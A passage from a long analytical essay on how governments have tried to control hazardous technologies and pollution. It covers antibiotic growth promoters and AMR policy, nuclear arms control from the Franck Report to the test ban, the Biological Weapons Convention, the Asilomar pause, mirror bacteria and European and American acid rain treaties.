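The declaration also invited four international agencies, for health, food, the environment and animal health, to set up an independent scientific panel in 2025. A UN advisory group had proposed such a panel in 2019, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025) gave 10 December 2025 as the planned launch date, but the event that day only advanced discussions on setting the panel up. One obstacle, according to GARDP's *Why the IPEA Matters Now*, is that the invitation did not settle who had the legal authority to create the panel. WHO's plan of May 2026 counts the panel among existing bodies, yet in September United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial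 Resistance* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

In May 2026 the Assembly adopted an updated plan that runs to 2036 and puts prevention ahead of new drugs. In it, the Assembly calls on countries to phase out growth promoters, starting with those that matter most in medicine, but sets no deadline. Ministers were due to meet in Abuja, Nigeria, from 6 to 8 December 2026. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that under the draft "Abuja Compact" before them, governments would recommit to the 2024 goals and include the cost in their ordinary budgets.

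The two action plans and two UN declarations do not legally oblige any government to limit antibiotic use, and no country faces a penalty for missing the 2030 target. Binding limits exist only in national and European law. EU rules that took effect in 2022 forbid farmers to use antibiotics routinely or as a substitute for good hygiene, and the same legislation extends the ban on growth promoters to foreign farms that export animal products to the EU.

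### Why there is no treaty

Three linked companies supplied the lead additive in the United States, but millions of doctors, pharmacists, vets and farmers decide when to use an antibiotic. Vaccines and clean water reduce infections but cannot cure them, so antibiotic treatment lacks the cheap substitute that made growth promoters easy to ban.

Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance. In 2025, 104 countries reported data to WHO's surveillance system for resistance and antibiotic use in people. For animals, 71 per cent of countries said they used no growth promoters in 2022, but that figure relies on governments' own reports. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* describes strong opposition from agribusiness and vets to more open reporting. Denmark keeps better records. It has registered veterinary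 prescriptions by farm since 2000, and since 2010 it has warned pig farms that use far more antibiotics than average. Few poor countries could afford such a system soon.

Poor countries have another reason for caution, because a rule that only doctors may supply antibiotics could leave villages that have no doctor without the drugs. New antibiotics pose a different problem. Doctors should keep them in reserve, so companies earn little from them. Britain now pays some manufacturers a subscription that does not depend on sales, but such schemes need governments willing to pay for drugs they hope not to use.

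Supporters of a treaty want to address these difficulties in a single bargain. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* argued in 2015 that governments need to pursue access, conservation and innovation together, and that they may need an international legal framework to do so. Rich countries would pay for laboratories, medicines and research, and poorer ones would restrict unnecessary use. Neither side has much reason to act first without some assurance that the other will do its part. Thailand's delegate to the 2026 Assembly said that strong global mechanisms can sustain commitment when governments change. This argument has some force, since most national plans have no dedicated funding.

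The case against a treaty is that it would be slow to negotiate and hard to enforce. Even the non-binding 2026 plan stalled for months because Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia objected to wording that companies would share technology only on voluntary terms. The same dispute is holding up the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that the Assembly approved in 2025. Countries cannot ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and EEAS's *The EU at the World Health Assembly* reports that governments have extended those talks by another year. To get a treaty approved, negotiators might also have to weaken it until it required little change.

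A narrower treaty that banned only growth promoters would avoid most of these problems. The substitutes are known, and importing countries could refuse meat from farms that broke the rules, as EU law already provides. But the treaty would not cover antibiotic treatment in people, where overuse is widespread. An August 2026 study that Fletcher cites found persistent overuse in 72 per cent of the countries and territories with data.

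## Nuclear weapons and engineered organisms, 1945–2026

Refiners added lead to petrol and farmers added antibiotics to feed to save money, but a government may want a dangerous weapon because a rival might get it. That makes it riskier to give the weapon up alone. Denmark lost little by giving up antibiotic growth promoters while its neighbours kept using them, but a country that gives up its nuclear weapons could lose a war if an enemy secretly keeps some.

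Suppose two rival states each decide whether to arm. If neither does, the result is worth 10 to each, and if both do, it is worth 4. A state that disarms alone gets 0. If being the only armed state is worth 8, each does better by disarming if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. Inspection can supply that confidence. If being the only armed state is worth 12, each does better by arming, whatever it expects of the other. Inspection then helps only if it exposes cheating early enough for the other state to rearm. Much of the argument about the atomic bomb after 1945 was, in effect, about whether being the only armed state was worth more than mutual disarmament.

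### Warnings from inside the bomb project

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control, meaning binding regulation of atomic weapons and materials by treaty or an international body. Neither leader took the advice. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

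In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, James Franck and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a fuller warning. It was secret, so at first only officials could act on it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union was very likely to have uranium. It predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level. The report also warned that a larger arsenal would not protect American cities from a surprise attack.

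The seven scientists therefore opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They thought that if the United States did so, other countries would not trust it when it later proposed a ban. They suggested demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island instead. They also outlined two ways to control nuclear weapons. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for weapons, which would also rule out nuclear power. Or the board could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium mined, which would require more trust. Either way, they wrote, "no paper agreement can be sufficient". They believed that governments wanted an agreement and that only mistrust stood in the way.

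The Franck Report's technical forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. He claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output, and he doubted that Soviet engineers could use the low-grade ore he thought they had. The political forecast is harder to judge, because nobody can know how talks would have gone if the United States had only demonstrated the bomb.

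### Inspection first or disarmament first

The bombing of Japan immediately put atomic weapons on the international agenda. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of control. By March a group of consultants to the US State Department, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had drafted a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report proposed that an international authority own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, because the group thought inspectors could not reliably police plants run by national governments. An inspector who found such a plant in national hands would then know its owner was cheating, without having to work out what the plant was for.

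President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet response five days later.

| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority surveys uranium supplies and takes control of dangerous plants | All parties renounce atomic weapons |
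| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Their owners destroy them within three months |
| Punishment | Swift international penalties | Each country punishes violations under its own law |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

Baruch said in his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country needed "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its uranium and its plants while the United States still had bombs and could make more. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game. The Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its technical progress, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. A survey of Soviet plants would also have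 given American bombers a list of targets, and several American generals favoured a preventive attack. Gromyko's sequence would instead have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way of knowing whether Soviet scientists were building their own.

American officials had not settled what they were offering. According to a record published by the U.S. Department of State, a member of Baruch's delegation said at a 1946 meeting that the delegation's thinking "had not completely jelled" on whether any atomic bombs should exist anywhere. An admiral worried that the public believed the United States had already agreed to destroy its own bombs.

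Baruch concentrated on the veto. Critics, including the under secretary of state, Dean Acheson, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council decided.

The Soviet Union did change its position on inspection. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the country appeared to oppose verification altogether. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that by 9 November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. The two sides still disagreed about which steps should come first. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council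 then kept the plan from going further.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Even with goodwill, the two sides might not have agreed on inspection. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin thought vital to his country's survival, and anything less would have left the Americans in doubt. Franck and his colleagues were right about the need for inspection, but they underestimated how much both governments wanted the weapon.

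Binding limits came later and applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which dismantled its own. Alliances helped keep the number low, because Japan and many NATO members could rely on American protection as a substitute for their own weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

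### Fallout and the test ban

Radioactive fallout gave nuclear powers a reason to limit testing to protect their own citizens. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with almost twice the expected force. Its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Negotiations on a test ban began the following year, and the UN General Assembly later passed a dozen resolutions on the subject.

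Strontium-90 in fallout behaves like calcium, so it passes into cow's milk and then into children's growing teeth. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring it in milk teeth, and a committee of scientists and citizens in St. Louis took up the idea. The physician Louise Reiss ran the survey. Volunteers collected teeth through schools, more than 300,000 by 1969, and gave each donor a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In 1963 the committee announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951, and Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of a test ban treaty.

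The survey measured exposure, as Clair Patterson's work on lead did, and did not show that any child had fallen ill. Its political effect is also easy to overstate. Nuclear tests were suspended in late 1958, before the survey's laboratory opened in 1961, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably helped persuade President Eisenhower to suspend them. The survey may well have won Senate votes for the test ban treaty in 1963, but it cannot explain why the Soviet government agreed to the treaty.

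Verification was the main obstacle through eight years of talks. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a ban needed no inspectors because other countries would detect any nuclear explosion. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest. In 1958 experts from eight countries, East and West, agreed on a network of 170 to 180 stations on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would still have to visit some sites to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. American tests then showed that this was harder than the experts had thought.

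The dispute narrowed to a few inspections a year. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three on its territory, and the United States and Britain eventually asked for at least seven. They also disagreed over how large an area a team could search, who would belong to it and what would justify an inspection. Meanwhile, the three powers had voluntarily stopped testing. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would.

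The negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they could not agree how to check for them. Britain and the United States had offered a ban without underground tests in 1962, but the Soviet Union had refused. In May 1963, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 34 American senators proposed a resolution calling for such a ban. Khrushchev, by then the Soviet premier, endorsed the idea in July, and the three governments agreed a text within ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* explains that it covered tests in the air, in space and under water, where both sides thought their existing detection systems were good enough.

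The treaty is unusually good evidence that verifiability matters, because the same governments, negotiating over the same weapons in the same year, banned the tests they could detect from afar but allowed underground tests, which they could not. But underground testing also let states continue developing weapons, so the parties gave up much less than they would have under a full ban. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much each factor mattered. In 1991, when other countries tried to extend the treaty to underground tests, the United States said it would block any such amendment. It held at the time that it needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so verification was no longer the only obstacle, if it ever had been.

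The treaty reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons because testing underground cost much more. France and China refused to sign.

### A ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further on paper. It forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were thus the ready substitute that Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind.

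The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Biological weapons are also harder to detect than underground nuclear tests, which shake the ground, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, ratified it and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to do much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior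 scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

Ken Alibek, once deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding a programme. The lack of inspection let the Soviet Union cheat safely. If many Soviet officials shared Alibek's suspicion, it also did harm by leaving the United States unable to prove that it was not cheating. But a stricter treaty was probably not available in 1972, when the Soviet government was still resisting inspectors on its soil. Negotiators spent the later 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of its defence laboratories and drug companies.

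Paul Scharre takes a more favourable view of such bans in his 2018 book *Army of None*, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He argues that countries keep to a ban mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that complete bans, including the one on biological weapons, have fared better than complicated rules about how to use a weapon. This is a fair point about use in war, but the convention also bans possession, and the Soviet Union violated that ban for some two decades.

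### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists can sometimes stop dangerous work themselves. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that some of the altered bacteria might be dangerous if they escaped. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment should remain off limits.

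In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into binding rules for the laboratories it funded, but private companies could ignore them. Congress debated a national law but never passed one, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules compulsory for every laboratory within its limits. ORF Middle East, a research institute, traces the biosafety levels now used in laboratories worldwide to the Asilomar guidelines.

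The seven-month pause was easy to lift because the people who had called for it wanted to do the experiments. The research promised new medicines and knowledge, and safer laboratories let scientists do most of it without the feared hazard. A few public bodies paid for most of the work and could insist on the new precautions. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as the expected dangers failed to appear. The warning may have been close to a false alarm, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the early precautions.

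Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. While American biologists held back from some experiments, Soviet officials were setting up an organisation to apply the new genetics to weapons. Scientists who depend on public grants and each other's good opinion can enforce a pause among themselves, but not on a secret military programme.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things, including DNA and the building blocks of proteins, come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms might escape many of the natural defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and called on researchers not to create them. Some of them had earlier worked towards making mirror life. The forum post *biological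 risk from the mirror world*, published the same day, put the technology decades away unless AI or some other advance sped up biology.

The warning about mirror bacteria came earlier than those about lead, antibiotics or nuclear weapons, before the hazard or any industry that depended on it existed. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued it do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The direct benefit of making them also looks small, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without building an organism. But NTI's *Risky Business* warns that a sophisticated and well-funded group might want mirror organisms to evade disease surveillance or medical treatment. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, may therefore be too confident in arguing that scientific curiosity is the only motive for creating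 mirror life and that curiosity does not start an arms race.

The response has been quick but mostly voluntary. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at making mirror organisms. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published an explanation of the danger. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the WHO supports continued work on useful mirror molecules but wants clear limits on organisms that can reproduce.

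The remaining disagreement is about where to set those limits. Some research on mirror molecules could produce better drugs and also bring a mirror cell closer. A ban on the finished organism would allow that research but might come too late, while a ban on the earlier steps would hinder some medical research. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that experts widely agree about the danger but that preventing it is harder than one might expect. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Such a test could help expose a breach, but only after someone had made the organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, then using these to prepare for government regulation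 of the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible.

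## Acid rain in Europe and North America, 1967–1999

Acid rain was easier to negotiate about than the atomic bomb because countries don't emit sulphur dioxide to gain power over their rivals. But wind can carry the gas hundreds of kilometres, so the country that gets electricity from burning coal may not be the one where acid rain kills the fish.

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when they burn. In the air the gas turns into sulphuric acid, which comes down in rain and snow. Nitrogen oxides from engines and furnaces turn into nitric acid in a similar way. Soils rich in calcium neutralise the acid. The thin soils over much of Norway and Sweden have little calcium, so acid water runs off them into lakes and carries dissolved aluminium, which poisons fish.

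### A warning in a newspaper

The chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852, and Eville Gorham worked out much of the modern explanation in England and Canada between 1955 and 1963. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gorham's work met what he called a "thundering silence". The Swedish scientist Svante Odén won attention with an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in October 1967, entitled "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations ...". He argued that rain and surface water in Scandinavia had been growing more acidic for a decade because of rising sulphur emissions elsewhere in Europe. *A chronology of global air quality* lists Britain, Germany, France and Poland as the main countries he had in mind. A longer scientific report followed in 1968.

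Odén could make this case because Swedish scientists had been collecting rain across Europe since the mid-1950s, originally to find out how much it fertilised crops. Many Swedes criticised his case at first because the chemistry was poorly understood. But within weeks the government raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial countries.

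Most members of the OECD's air pollution committee thought that sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. They had some reason to think so, because Britain had relied on tall chimneys to disperse the gas after smog killed more than 2,000 Londoners in 1952, and air near the ground had improved even as total emissions rose. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed their minds by pointing out that radioactive fallout from Chinese bomb tests had crossed continents.

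The exporting countries also objected to the cost. *Sulphur dioxide*, Semb's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, recounts that a 1977 editorial in *Nature* called acid rain a million-dollar problem with a billion-dollar solution. The editorial compared the value of the lost fish with the price of removing sulphur from power station smoke. Erik Lykke of Norway's environment ministry replied that this left out the damage sulphur did to health, buildings and crops in the countries that emitted it. A 1981 OECD study partly supported him. It found that the fish and timber were worth little, but that the damage to buildings and materials alone was comparable to the cost of cutting emissions. If so, the exporters had a reason to cut emissions even if they disregarded the harm to their neighbours.

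### Who was polluting whom

In 1972 eleven OECD countries began a joint study, which the Norwegian Institute for Air Research coordinated. Spain, Portugal and Italy stayed out because they thought the problem did not concern them. The participants listed their sulphur emissions and measured sulphur in air and rain. Researchers then used a computer model to estimate where each country's emissions came down. They put the results in tables known as "blame matrices", which showed, for example, how much of the sulphur falling on Norway came from Britain. The study's 1977 report concluded that emissions from abroad measurably affected the air in every European country.

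The study covered only Western countries, so the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which had members in both Cold War blocs, started a wider monitoring network called EMEP. EMEP had modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow, so neither bloc had to rely entirely on the other's calculations.

At talks in 1978 the British delegation still doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who took part, recalls in UNECE's *Clearing the Air* (2004) that Norway and Sweden responded with figures showing that several times as much sulphur dioxide fell on their territory as they emitted. If three times as much sulphur fell on Norway as it emitted, at least two-thirds came from abroad, even if all of Norway's own emissions fell within its borders. The first EMEP results, at the end of 1978, supported Norway and Sweden.

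The sulphur's effects remained uncertain after its sources were known. A large Norwegian research programme that ended in 1980 found strong evidence that acid water was killing trout and salmon, but no significant evidence of harm to forests.

### A convention without limits

The 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution owed much to the Cold War. The Soviet Union wanted a high-level European conference on the environment, which several Western governments dismissed as propaganda. In 1978 the Soviet Union and Norway agreed to seek a treaty on acid rain. Norway would win over the other Nordic countries, and the Soviet Union would bring its allies. Soviet scientists had also estimated that acid rain caused more than $150 million in damage a year to farming in the western Soviet Union, and that the country received several times as much acid rain from abroad as it sent to its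 western neighbours.

The treaty was a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves specific obligations to later treaties called protocols. The parties promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce it. Britain and West Germany had resisted anything more specific. *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025) quotes the Swedish diplomat Lars Björkbom, who recalled that few governments had urgent environmental aims. They wanted a safe subject on which the two blocs could talk, and most made sure that the obligations would be undemanding.

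### West Germany changes sides

West Germany then reversed its position within about three years. In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues published research linking sulphur to the death of German forests. Ulrich argued that acid was changing the soil and releasing aluminium, which can poison tree roots. The magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on the subject in November 1981. A 1982 government report classed 7.7 per cent of the forest area as damaged, and a 1984 survey found damage in 17 per cent.

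In *Reversing Course*, Sprinz and Wahl consider the rise of the Green Party an extremely important influence. Friedrich Zimmermann, the conservative interior minister, also fought for strict rules. His party governed Bavaria, which was heavily affected. In 1983 the government issued an ordinance requiring large power stations, including existing ones, to cut their emissions.

The government's environmental advisers supported cleaning power station smoke but were not convinced that sulphur was killing the trees. In March 1983 they warned that a policy justified only by forest damage from sulphur would lose credibility if that explanation proved wrong. Between 1982 and 1988 the government spent about 250 million marks on some 660 research projects, which pointed to many causes of forest decline, including air pollution. Along the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, several square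 kilometres of spruce had died where sulphur was most concentrated, but elsewhere the alarm was often exaggerated.

Forest damage made voters care about cutting emissions, but the policy was easier to defend on other grounds. One estimate put the cost of cutting West German sulphur emissions by 30 per cent at 1.4 billion marks a year, while air pollution did an estimated 3 to 4 billion marks of damage to buildings and materials. The damage figures are rough, and a 30 per cent cut would not have prevented all of the damage, but the country may well have gained from acting alone.

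West Germany had imposed the cost on its own industry and wanted its trading partners to bear it too. It pressed for a European Community directive on large power stations, adopted in 1988, and backed the Nordic countries' call for a treaty requiring a 30 per cent cut.

### The flat 30 per cent cut

The United States and Britain said there was no scientific justification for a 30 per cent cut. The Soviet bloc had also opposed the proposal, but changed sides. Björkbom attributed the change to the dispute over American Pershing II missiles, which many Germans did not want on their soil. Supporting the Nordic proposal gave Moscow another way to divide NATO.

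In July 1985, 21 countries signed the Helsinki Protocol, which required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996) notes that Britain, Poland and Spain, the three largest emitters to refuse, produced about 23 per cent of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980. The protocol had no trade measures to press them to join.

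A flat percentage is easy to understand and check, but it takes no account of where the sulphur lands or what it costs to remove. In 1988 the parties agreed to base the next round of negotiations on critical loads.

### Critical loads and the RAINS model

A critical load is the largest deposition of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive without unacceptable change. For soil, it depends mainly on how fast minerals break down and release calcium and similar substances that neutralise acid. If a soil can neutralise 20 units of acid a year and 100 units fall on it, deposition exceeds the critical load by 80 units.

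Scientists mapped critical loads, the amounts of acid that soil or water could take, across Europe. Negotiators needed to know only these limits, so they could avoid the dispute over what was killing the trees. As Semb points out, they no longer had to prove and price future damage. Someone still had to decide which changes were unacceptable, and the calculations simplified the biology.

Bringing all of Europe below its critical loads proved too difficult, so the negotiators aimed to close part of the gap. Semb gives the target as 60 per cent where the excess was greatest, while Wettestad gives a minimum of 50 per cent. In the example above, closing 60 per cent of the gap would reduce deposition from 100 to 52.

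RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, showed how to reach such a target at the lowest total cost. In simplified form, it solved this problem:

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_n} \sum_i C_i(r_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_{ij}(E_i - r_i) \le D_j \ \text{ for every area } j$$

Here $E_i$ is what country $i$ would emit without further cuts, $r_i$ is the size of its cut, and $C_i(r_i)$ is the cost of that cut. The share of country $i$'s emissions that lands on area $j$ is $t_{ij}$, which came from EMEP's work, and $D_j$ is the most that may fall on that area.

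Suppose removing a tonne of sulphur costs 200 in country A and 100 in country B, but 30 per cent of A's emissions land on a sensitive lake district and only 10 per cent of B's do. Keeping a tonne out of the lakes then costs about 667 through cuts in A and 1,000 through cuts in B. The model would start with cuts in A, even though they cost twice as much per tonne removed.

The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, set very unequal targets. Patt reports in *Transboundary Air Pollution* that Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87 per cent and Greece by only 4. Britain accepted a cut of 80 per cent from its 1980 level by 2010. Even that would have left British emissions about 50 per cent above the level that critical loads implied.

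The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 applied the same method to several pollutants. It set national limits for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which help form ground-level ozone. It had to cover them together because nitrogen oxides contribute to both acid rain and ozone. When governments revised the protocol in 2012, their main concern was human health, and they added fine particles.

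### The American market in sulphur

In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain, and the Reagan administration argued that it should know more before imposing costly controls. Members of Congress from states that mined high-sulphur coal also blocked several acid rain bills. The programme confirmed that acid rain was damaging sensitive lakes and streams, but it found fewer acid lakes and less forest damage than many had feared, which is partly why acid rain later appeared on lists of alleged false alarms.

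Canada, which received much of the American pollution, pressed for action. Canadian scientists had acidified a small lake to see what would happen. According to the Cary Institute's *The bittersweet story of how we stopped acid rain*, photographs of the lake's starving fish and pressure from campaigners helped persuade policymakers. The deadlock in Washington ended after George H. W. Bush, who had promised to act, won the presidency in 1988 and a senator from Maine replaced one from coal-mining West Virginia as majority leader.

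The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The first limits applied to 110 large plants in 1995, and most others came under the cap in 2000. The government gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Instruments in the chimneys recorded emissions, and a plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to pay a fine, initially $2,000 a ton, and make up the excess.

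Plants could trade allowances. If one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another for $500, the first can remove an extra ton and sell the spare allowance to the second for $300. Each is $200 better off, and total emissions are the same.

The programme cost less than most people had expected. Early forecasts of the price of an allowance were commonly several hundred dollars, but the price at the government's 1996 auction was about $70. Forecasts of the total cost were often several billion dollars a year, while later estimates were mostly between one and three billion. Trading explains only part of the saving, because railway deregulation had already made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper in the Midwest, and smoke-cleaning equipment improved.

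The market later collapsed. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that would have made each allowance cover less pollution in eastern states, and prices rose above $1,500. A court ruled against the agency in 2008, partly because trading across a region could not guarantee that each state would stop harming its downwind neighbours. The agency replaced the rule with one that restricted trading between states and required separate allowances. By 2012 the original allowances sold for less than a dollar. Emissions continued to fall because of stricter rules and a shift from coal to natural gas.

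### How much the treaties did

The parties to the Helsinki Protocol cut their emissions by about 48 per cent on average, and all met the 30 per cent target. But most had other reasons to cut. West Germany's emissions were more than 30 per cent below their 1980 level by 1986, the year before it ratified the protocol, because of its own ordinance. France replaced oil-fired power with nuclear power. Sweden had begun planning limits on sulphur in fuel oil in 1967 and, according to Bäckstrand and Selin's *Sweden* (2000), benefited from earlier investment in saving energy. In eastern Europe, emissions fell sharply only when heavy industry collapsed around 1990. Britain, which had refused to sign, cut its emissions by 37 per cent.

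Statistical studies disagree about whether the sulphur protocols reduced emissions. *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) compared countries that ratified the protocols with others, using data from 30 European countries for 1960 to 2002, and found no significant effect. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) compared each party with a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose emissions had followed a similar path before 1980. The parties' emissions were 23 per cent below the comparison in 1985 and 22 per cent below in 1990. Isaksen argues that the earlier study missed this mainly because it allowed for a separate trend in each country, which absorbed most of the effect.

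The whole gap between the parties and other countries had opened by 1985, the year governments signed the protocol. When Isaksen started the comparison in 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the estimated effect was small and statistically insignificant. Governments may have acted early because the 1979 convention led them to expect limits. But, as Isaksen acknowledges, countries whose emissions were already falling may also have been more willing to sign. The estimate is better evidence that the parties diverged from other countries after 1980 than that the protocol caused the divergence.

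A stronger argument for the treaties is that they changed the positions of reluctant governments, and Britain is the best example. In the 1980s the British, Norwegian and Swedish science academies ran a joint research programme, which concluded that acid rain killed fish. The chairman of Britain's state electricity board then had to tell the prime minister that Norway's accusations were well founded. Britain had refused a 30 per cent cut in 1985 but accepted an 80 per cent cut in 1994.

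Even here, other factors helped the convention reduce emissions. Britain had come to see that acid rain was causing damage at home, the 1988 European directive already required it to cut emissions, and North Sea gas offered a cleaner replacement for coal. Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, found that the cost of cuts and access to technology were more closely associated with a country's support for regulation than international factors were. The treaties probably hastened cuts that were becoming cheaper anyway. Their clearest contribution was the shared measurements, which made it hard for any government to keep denying its part in the damage.

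The sources of sulphur dioxide were also relatively easy to regulate. The European Environment Agency notes that most of it comes from a small number of large plants. Ammonia emissions, which come mainly from farms, had fallen by only 20 to 30 per cent in Europe by 2019.

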